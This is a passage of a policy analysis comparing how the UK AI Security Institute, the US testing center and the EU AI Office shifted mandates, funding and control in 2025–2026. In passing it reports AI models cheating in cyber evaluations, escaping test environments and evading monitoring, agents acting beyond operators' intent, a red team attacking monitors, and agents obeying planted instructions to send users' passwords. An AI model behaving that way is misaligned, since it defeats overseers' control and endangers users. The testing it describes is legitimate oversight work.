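Ministers still included loss of control in later descriptions of the institute's work. In October 2025 a government minister in the House of Lords told a fellow peer about four areas of its research: cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems" (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In February 2026 an MP asked how the department defined loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

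A minister's list is weak evidence of what the institute's staff do, and their grants and publications are better evidence. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers to work on making AI systems act as people intend. Alignment has little to do with crime or hostile states, so an institute that had turned entirely to security would have had no obvious reason to fund it. By June 2026, the institute said its total grant funding was more than £15 million.

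Posts on the institute's website from the summer of 2026 cover both loss of control and hacking. One describes how its "Control Red Team" attacked the systems that leading AI companies use to monitor their own models. This is research on loss of control because a model that could evade the monitors could act without its developers knowing. In the work on hacking, the institute and the US center tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

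The Kimi test follows Kyle's instruction to examine models from anywhere. Governments can also use it to see how far a rival country's developers have got, which is useful for industrial policy as well as for safety. A single test can serve all three purposes, and readers can't tell from its title which of them the people who commissioned it had in mind.

In another post, from July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. The researchers had set out to measure how well models could hack, which is a security question. They also learned that models would try to score well by means the testers hadn't intended, which bears on whether people can trust and control the models. Anyone sorting the institute's publications into "security" and "safety" by subject would probably file this one under security, even though its findings also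 concern safety.

Work on alignment and loss of control therefore survived the renaming, and it probably grew in absolute terms. After the renaming, the institute started the Alignment Project, had a team attacking companies' monitors by 2026, and received more money overall. The share of the institute's effort spent on this work could still have fallen. The £15 million figure covers grants on every subject, and a few posts from one month are too few to show a trend over three years.

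Bias is different because Lloyd's list left it out, and in October 2026 Narayan, by then the minister for AI, described work on social harms as something the government was doing outside the institute. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) spoke of banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Narayan was working on such harms with another cabinet minister, Lisa Nandy, and gave the institute no part in that work. By then nearly twenty months had passed since Kyle's letter, long enough to regard the removal of bias from the institute's remit as lasting. The institute's mission has drifted on this one subject, though away from planned work more than from established work.

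### Money and people

Sunak's promise to keep funding the institute at the taskforce's level until 2030 was a political one, which a later chancellor could break.

In October 2026, Labour's chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers or how it will be divided among research teams.

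Under the heading of AI security, the Treasury's list also included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for using AI in cyber defence, and £70 million for a centre that will search the country's critical infrastructure for weaknesses. The institute's £120 million was a little under 30 percent of the £415 million total. Most of the new money went to programmes outside the institute that defend Britain from particular threats, and much less went to the study of AI models.

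On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cited £500 million from the same Budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The £500 million pays for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, so it can't be treated as the institute's budget.

Narayan said in the Imperial speech that the institute had "over a hundred" technical experts, a large number for a body of this kind. The figure does not show how many of them work on loss of control and how many on weapons or crime.

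Narayan compared the institute with Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Unlike the institute, the inspectors had laws to enforce. When a peer asked in 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding powers, Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

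### From the science department to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and within weeks broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office has since handled the institute's public announcements, including *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the two issued jointly in October. At the end of November the institute's website still listed the old department as its parent, although that department's responsibilities had already passed to others.

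The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister than before but with no greater legal independence. Burnham moved it by announcement, just as Kyle had renamed it.

In 2023 Sunak's ministers left the promotion of AI to other officials in the institute's department. In 2026 Burnham moved the institute, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. He also set up an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce, to drive overall strategy and unlock AI's "opportunities" for growth and public services. Different staff still handle testing and promotion, but, as in 2023, they share a department, which is now the one closest to the prime minister.

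Kyle's decision to take bias away from the institute looks worse after the department's break-up. He justified it on the grounds that the rest of the department was dealing with bias, but the department lasted only another seventeen months. The government's account of where the department's work would go mentions neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor AI assurance, though officials may well have moved them elsewhere.

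Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the reorganisation was a mistake. Dunlop points out that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split across two departments. This kind of confusion can slow a research body down even if nobody wants to change its purpose.

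The institute had already come close to the centre of power, as Jade Leung's jobs show. In May 2026 she was both Starmer's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

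These pairings let a warning from the testers reach the prime minister quickly, because the same person works for both. But an adviser to the prime minister also has to help with the prime minister's other aims. In a single sentence, Narayan thanked Leung for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK. Nothing in the announcement suggests that one job distorted the other, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

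On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that a meeting it had requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. The request was small, and the delay may only reflect a summer of reorganisation. However, MPs are among the few outsiders with the standing to ask the institute what it has stopped doing, and the institute has no statutory duty to answer them because it was created without legislation.

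### The warnings of autumn 2026

On the day the committee wrote, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that in a series of incidents over the summer, AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported such cases.

In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and the agent alone decided how to do it. By this account, no criminal or hostile state was involved. These were safety incidents in the older sense, and one of the affected organisations was the institute itself, the public body whose job was to study them. Its willingness to report its own incident counts in favour of its record on publication, since few results could have been less welcome.

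Narayan also cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

The institute's most prominent publication was a letter its two directors sent to the prime minister on 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, as transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable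 systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

This is close to the work described in the founding paper, whose section on loss of control proposed tracking whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which might lead to rapid advances. The institute's mission was to minimise surprise from such advances. Three years later, after the institute had been renamed, its directors were warning a prime minister about this possibility.

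The letter is weaker evidence of independence. Burnham received it on a Sunday and, according to his office, asked the institute to publish it. It came out on the Monday, when he wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. A letter that embarrassed the government, for example by criticising one of its deals with an AI company, would be a harder test.

Politics also affected how the public heard the warning. Burnham read out a passage in which the directors called it highly uncertain how far the use of AI to build AI would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement. He then added, in his own words, that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that remark to the institute's letter, so its readers would have thought the institute was more confident than the passage indicated.

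Two days after the letter, on 1 December, the institute published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network used to test whether models can hack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a mistake in its own setup had given the models extra access at the start. The test is clearly security work, and a model that can pass it would also be harder to contain if it escaped its operators' control.

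Burnham's plans would expand the institute's work. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he has offered its expertise to other countries. The first of his four principles for an international agreement is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Another is keeping AI away from "bad actors". In February 2025 Kyle had put misuse first and added a paragraph about the models themselves. By November 2026 the prime minister had reversed that order but kept the institute's name.

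### Did the security label protect the institute?

A defender of Kyle's decision could argue that it saved the institute. No party wants to look careless about terrorism or cyberattacks, whereas research on bias attracts political opposition. With a narrower remit, the institute would have powerful supporters in the Home Office and the security services, and a new prime minister would find it hard to cut.

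The events of 2026 fit this argument. The institute survived a change of prime minister and the loss of its department within a few weeks of each other. It couldn't count on the new prime minister's enthusiasm, since Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham, who was about to take office. Four months later, the institute had more money and a place in the prime minister's own part of government.

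But the institute had already survived a bigger political change under its old name. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the institute had "safety" in its title and bias in its remit, and Labour kept it. The 2026 change was a handover within one party. If a broad remit was a serious danger, the 2024 transition should have been harder to survive than the 2026 one.

Events in 2026 may also explain the support the institute received that year. In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham told MPs that in November the National Cyber Security Centre received reports of more AI-assisted cyberattacks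 than in the previous six months combined. A government facing that increase would have wanted expert testers regardless of the institute's name.

The Mythos test suggests that security work helped the institute, but its staff had been doing that work since 2023 under the first of their original priorities. It is hard to find any benefit from narrowing the remit by dropping bias. When Burnham praised the institute as "a global asset", he credited Sunak with establishing it and had just quoted its warning about control. The letter containing that warning would have fallen outside the remit of an institute confined to weapons and crime.

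These objections don't rule out one version of the argument, that dropping bias and freedom of speech may have prevented an attack on the institute, perhaps from people who regarded such work as censorship. There would be little evidence of an attack that was prevented. Kyle wrote that the change matched "public expectations" but cited no survey and named no critic. This version would be much more convincing if correspondence from early 2025 showed that someone with influence wanted to cut the institute because of its work on bias.

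The label did not guarantee that companies would cooperate, and the institute's access still depended on developers' goodwill. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

A security remit also risks duplicating other bodies' work. The National Cyber Security Centre already advises the country on hacking, the defence laboratory already employs scientists who understand weapons, and the October package added an AI biosecurity laboratory and a centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities. The more the institute's work resembles theirs, the easier it becomes for a chancellor seeking savings to propose a merger. Its research on whether people can keep control of advanced AI would then be its best argument for remaining separate, because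 none of those other bodies has that job.

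## How control over the US center changed through its name, leaders and reporting lines

The American counterpart of the UK institute also dates from November 2023, when President Biden's administration announced it. Three years later it had its third name, no permanent director and a budget about an eighth of the British institute's. It was still formally part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce, but White House officials had told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested.

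### Two new names

President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025, removing the directives the institute existed to carry out. The institute was not part of the American delegation to that winter's AI summit in Paris, and it narrowly escaped deep cuts by Trump's Department of Government Efficiency. In May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, officials had settled on a name that kept the word "safety", and a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities.

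Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so the change gave companies no new freedom.

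The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new wording by 30 September. The center's new name was one of many such edits across the government, whereas in 2025 Lutnick had singled out the center and rewritten its duties.

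### The three remits compared

Under Biden, the institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread safety practices and support related institutions. The founding announcement also assigned it to work on standards for authenticating AI-generated content, so that people could tell a fake photograph from a real one. Lutnick replaced these goals with six duties, shown in the table beside the earlier goals.

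| Subject | Under Biden, 2023–24 | Lutnick's duties, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | In scope, as threats to national security and public safety | The named focus of the center's evaluations |
| Guidelines for developers | Safety practices, including draft guidance on misuse | Ways to measure and improve security |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
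| Science of AI safety | The first goal | No mention |
| Individual rights | Among the risks considered | No mention |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate duty | Rate their abilities, their adoption and the state of international competition |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | No separate duty | Look for both in adversaries' systems |
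| Work abroad | A network of similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |

The second renaming left the duties Lutnick had given the center nearly unchanged. The center's page on NIST's website lists the same six duties, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick's version twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner in work on standards. The current version refers only to NIST staff, though this may be routine editing.

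None of the six duties contains the word "safety". They direct the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is harder to exclude from that phrase now than in 2025, when it was mostly a prediction and many readers would have thought it didn't qualify. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about tens of thousands of incidents under examination, in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to, the risk is demonstrable and plainly bears on national security. The present wording allows the center's director to study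 loss of control but doesn't require it.

Individual rights have no comparable way back into the center's work. An evaluation of whether a model gives worse medical advice to some patients does not concern national security, foreign influence or competition between countries. Lutnick's statement dropped such harms by not mentioning them, whereas Peter Kyle, the British minister, said that the UK institute would not focus on bias and said who else would handle it.

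The additions changed the center's character more than the omissions did. It must now judge foreign AI systems and also argue for American ones. If its testers found a serious fault in a leading American model while a foreign government was considering a rule against that kind of fault, the center would have a reason to publish the finding as a testing body and a reason to withhold it as a representative of US interests. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but nothing in the six duties settles which role should take priority.

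### Three heads in one year

Wood and Waterman studied seven American agencies and found that appointments changed what an agency did more than budgets or reorganisations did. The administration has repeatedly replaced the US center's leaders, and none has stayed long. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, the center's director lost the job in April 2026 within days of being hired.

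The next director, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career managing government science, including as head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science and acting head of that department's agency for high-risk energy research. Before joining the center, he advised the deputy commerce secretary. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), which quotes no reason from Fall.

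Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head of the center. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

An empty post can weaken an agency even if the president has no particular plan for it. Raman also runs all of NIST, which leaves less time than a full-time director would have to defend the small center in disputes with other departments. Researchers may also hesitate to start a two-year project that the next director could cancel. The Associated Press reported staff departures but not how many people had left or why. However, Raman's double role keeps the center tied to a scientific agency, and a permanent director chosen for political loyalty might have done more to redirect the testers' work.

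### A budget that has not grown

The center receives $10 million a year, about what it started with. Since then, AI companies have released many more models, and more of them can act on their own for hours, which makes testing slower and more complicated. The center's budget therefore covers a shrinking share of the testing the government might want.

Many people have called for a stronger center. When Lutnick renamed the institute, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority, MacKenzie reported. OpenAI made its call in June 2026. Cantwell and Rounds asked the White House to ensure that the center had the budget and technical expertise to keep pace with new models. Their request is a little odd coming from legislators, because Congress decides the funding. The president's budget proposals matter, and department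 heads can move some funds, but legislators who want a bigger center do not have to wait for the White House to agree.

The low budget is better evidence of how seriously successive governments took the work than of a new purpose, since the institute was also small under Biden. Outsiders can also use the budget as a simple check on claims that the center has become more important.

### The order to stop publishing

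On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order, signed the week before, on voluntary reviews of advanced models. The center could still test models and share results with other agencies.

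Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a sensible reason to withhold some results, because a report showing exactly which questions about making weapons a model answered could help someone make one. But a public body can usually describe how it tested a model and how well the model did without publishing the dangerous details. The UK institute does this with its cyber tests, including those of the strongest American models.

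The first known objection from Congress came from a Republican and was based on competitiveness. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. In the letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help American researchers and companies improve their models and their own tests. He also praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He supported the National Security Agency's part in AI testing and wanted the two bodies to work together, with the center's research published "to the extent possible". Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, even though the center is part of the Commerce Department.

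Congress asked about the halt in August, according to the Associated Press, but its questions do not seem to have produced a public explanation. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or handed over a single document, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint was about the department as a whole, not the center in particular, but the department would have to account for the center to her committee.

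By August the official reason for the pause had become less convincing, because administration officials had finished a framework for the voluntary reviews and were briefing selected companies on it. Semafor reported that they had decided not to release it to the public. In November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group, Protect Democracy Project, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September after a lawsuit. The halt at the center therefore looks more like part of a wider preference for secrecy about AI testing than a short delay while officials organised a new system.

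The center still publishes some work, however. It released draft guidance on measuring uplift in November. Its website also carries research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and news of an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story. The findings it no longer publishes are mainly those about American frontier models. This pattern would be consistent with a rule that treats Chinese models differently, but no one in the administration has announced one.

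### Who gives the center its orders

The center is still part of NIST. Lutnick said in June 2025 that it would stay there, and *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) placed it there in July 2026. An October letter from Cantwell and Rounds describes it as NIST's, and its web page is on NIST's site. In November, the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the same article called NIST its parent institute.

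It is less clear who runs the center day to day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior center officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told the site that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month of the abrupt firing and Fall's appointment. If the account is right, Fall never had sole charge of the center under Lutnick, and Cairncross already had a role in running it when he helped order the halt in publishing.

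The Associated Press account in November is vaguer. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account is based on a published order. Both come from people who know the administration well and describe the same shift in control, but they differ on how formal it is.

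A White House official told The Information that the center was moved because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. This explanation is plausible, since the center's testers could hardly give useful advice to officials whose plans they learned from the newspapers. By October those officials included Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had put in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump had also announced the new force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies.

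Andy Burnham similarly transferred the UK institute to the Cabinet Office, but he announced the move, and the whole institute went with its directors still in charge. The informal US arrangement is harder to scrutinise. If a White House official asks one of the center's staff to hold back a finding, the request may never pass through the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could truthfully tell Congress that his department had given no instruction to withhold it. The staff member would also find it harder to refuse because the center has no permanent director to appeal to.

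### What the tests of Chinese models are for

The clearest new task Lutnick gave the center is evaluating foreign AI. The best-known of these evaluations, published at the end of September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The American models generally did better, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks.

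In one security test, the testers planted malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on, such as an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those running on the American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did.

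These results serve different purposes. An agent that obeys planted instructions endangers its own user, so a hospital choosing software would want to know about this flaw wherever the software was made. A model that complies with malicious requests endangers other people, and the old institute would have measured this kind of risk. The test for political claims is about foreign influence. Comparisons of price and general ability help American companies sell their models, but have little to do with safety unless they show that a model has gained a dangerous skill.

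Budd's letter mixes these purposes. In it, Budd credits the center with helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" and presents this as part of America's fight to lead the world in AI. It is fair to suspect that a center with a duty to secure American dominance would choose tests that flattered American models. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, researchers elsewhere can check the center's results by running similar tests. They can't do this for unreleased American models, so it matters more that the center publish its tests of those.

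The US center and the UK institute jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber skills and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Governments can use the result to estimate how soon dangerous hacking skills may reach anyone with enough computers to run a downloaded model, and trade officials can use it to gauge America's lead. The center has also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Assessing Chinese models is the new duty of 2025 that has most clearly become regular work, continuing despite a change of name, the departure of two directors and the halt in publishing.

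Much of the DeepSeek evaluation would have fitted the institute of 2024, so the tests do not show that the center has abandoned its old purpose. The balance of published work is better evidence of whether it has. If the public can see detailed results for Chinese models but not for American ones, foreign AI will look like the main source of danger, even if the testers are finding serious problems in American models.

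### The export order against Anthropic

The center could test a model and warn about it, but could not keep it off the market. Lutnick showed that the Commerce Department could do so through export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreign buyers. On 12 June 2026 he sent a letter to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, placing two of the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under these controls.

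According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to anyone outside the US or to any foreign person inside it. The second group included some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not comply while keeping the service running, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

PBS reported in an interview by Sy and Hudgins that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said in the interview that national security and cybersecurity officials then grew worried and acted very quickly. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

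In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the technical case. It said that the government's letter gave no details, and that the reported method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same weaknesses without any trick. Anthropic also said that it had worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers before the launch, and that they had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without any tester finding a method that defeated them across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but Ramkumar said that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted.

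The US center had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, so it was the natural body to check Jassy's claim. No public account from June describes it doing so. Its staff may have advised Lutnick privately, but the government explained, defended and eventually withdrew the order without citing any finding by the center.

The withdrawal came on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which relied on an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bureau had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them. Lutnick also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). His use of "alignment"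 is closer to loyalty to a country than to the word's meaning in research.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June directive the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Lutnick is responsible for both the center and the export bureau, so the power to stop a model stayed within the department. However, the bureau's officials held that power, and they are trained to ask whether a technology might reach an adversary. The center's staff, whose job was to measure a model's behaviour, had no recorded part in the decision. The bureau's question suits a risk such as theft by a foreign government, but keeping foreigners away from a model would not help much if the model might deceive its own operators.

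Some of the testing work also moved to other agencies. The executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers. Lutnick's 2025 remit had limited the center to leading unclassified evaluations, so the order did not formally take this task away from it. But people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The center kept a place in the reviews, and in October Reuters still described it as having a role in testing models before deployment. It was now one of several government AI testers rather than the main one, and the newer testers had more powerful backers.

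### More influence or less independence?

When Lutnick announced the first new name, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's main role was more or less unchanged, and Carson's group agreed. In an opinion piece the following month, Carvao (2025), working from the same press release, saw the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness. FedScoop described the center's immediate work more accurately, since evaluations and company agreements continued. Carvao was more accurate about its direction, given the new duty to oppose foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards, though the public could still see much of the center's work until a year later.

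In November 2026, the Associated Press reported a newer disagreement over moving the center's officials closer to Trump. Some people argued that this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that politicians would influence its conclusions, or that the center would soften them to please the technology industry.

Within NIST, the center had a scientific reputation but few ways to make anyone act on its findings. A tester who reports to the national cyber director can raise a problem with someone who has the president's attention, which could make the center more influential. Signs of that influence should include, for instance, a larger budget, a permanent director, or a decision that officials defended by citing the center's results. By early November, the budget was the same and the center had no permanent director. The June order was the best opportunity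 so far for the center's evidence to count in public, but officials cited a different bureau. The senior officials' move is recent, so it may yet bring the benefits its supporters expect.

The case for lost independence is stronger, although the center never had legal independence. The commerce secretary could always give it orders, and Lutnick did so openly in 2025. But the center was part of a measurement agency that normally publishes its results, and a layer of scientists separated its testers from politicians. White House officials bypassed that layer when they ordered the halt, and the new reporting arrangement makes this easier to repeat. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell because the reports on American models are withheld.

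On present evidence, the president's security and technology advisers, rather than the AI companies it tests, have come to control the center, so the critics' fear about industry fits less well. A center captured by the companies would presumably do what they wanted, and OpenAI wanted it to have more money and support. Officials worried about cyberattacks and weapons ordered the center to stop publishing, and in the same month the government shut down the flagship product of one of its main partners. The companies may still benefit from the halt in publishing, because the public no longer sees how their newest models performed.

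The center's mission has drifted more on some subjects than on others. Individual rights and the authentication of AI-generated content have been missing from its remit for eighteen months, long enough to call the change lasting. The center has continued to work on cyber, biological and chemical risks under every name. The extent of the drift on loss of control is uncertain, because the remit permits work on the subject without naming it, and any findings would most likely be in the unpublished reports on American models.

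## How the mandates of AI safety bodies moved in the EU, Japan, Korea, Canada and elsewhere

Several governments outside Britain and the US combined safety with industrial policy from the start, so they had less to change. The EU is the clearest case. Its AI Office has a duty to help European companies compete, and it has far stronger powers over AI developers than the UK institute or the US center.

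### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in January 2024, while the AI Act was still a draft. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes implementing and enforcing the act the office's main task. It also requires the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that contributes to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, whose existing officials filled its first posts. An EU programme that funds the spread of digital technology covers its operating costs.

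Promoting AI was part of the European AI Office's remit from the start, so it counts as drift only if it has displaced the safety work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Only two, AI safety and regulation, enforce the AI Act, while the other four deal with research, innovation policy, health and the social benefits of AI. Alessandro Abate, the Oxford computer scientist who became the office's lead scientific adviser, has to support innovation and adoption as well as model testing.

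The enforcement units are larger than they appear on the organisation chart. They had 71 staff when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. The whole office had just over 140 people, including more than 40 in the safety unit, according to a commissioner's answer to Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* gives a slightly lower figure for the safety unit. By these counts, about half the office works on enforcement.

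The EU AI Office has been short of money and staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its funding at €46.5 million, less than half the UK institute's initial funding, and found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the UK institute in 2025.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to compel companies to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its escalating powers. The office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require changes or, in extreme cases, order the model off the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

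This remit explicitly includes loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists it among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, along with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter the same month, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also warned that the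 strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The EU amended the act while the office was preparing to enforce it. The amending law, the "digital omnibus" on AI, was meant to simplify the rules for business and came into force on 27 July 2026. It followed a campaign for deregulation that drew on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence: Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026), Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, called the law a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union".

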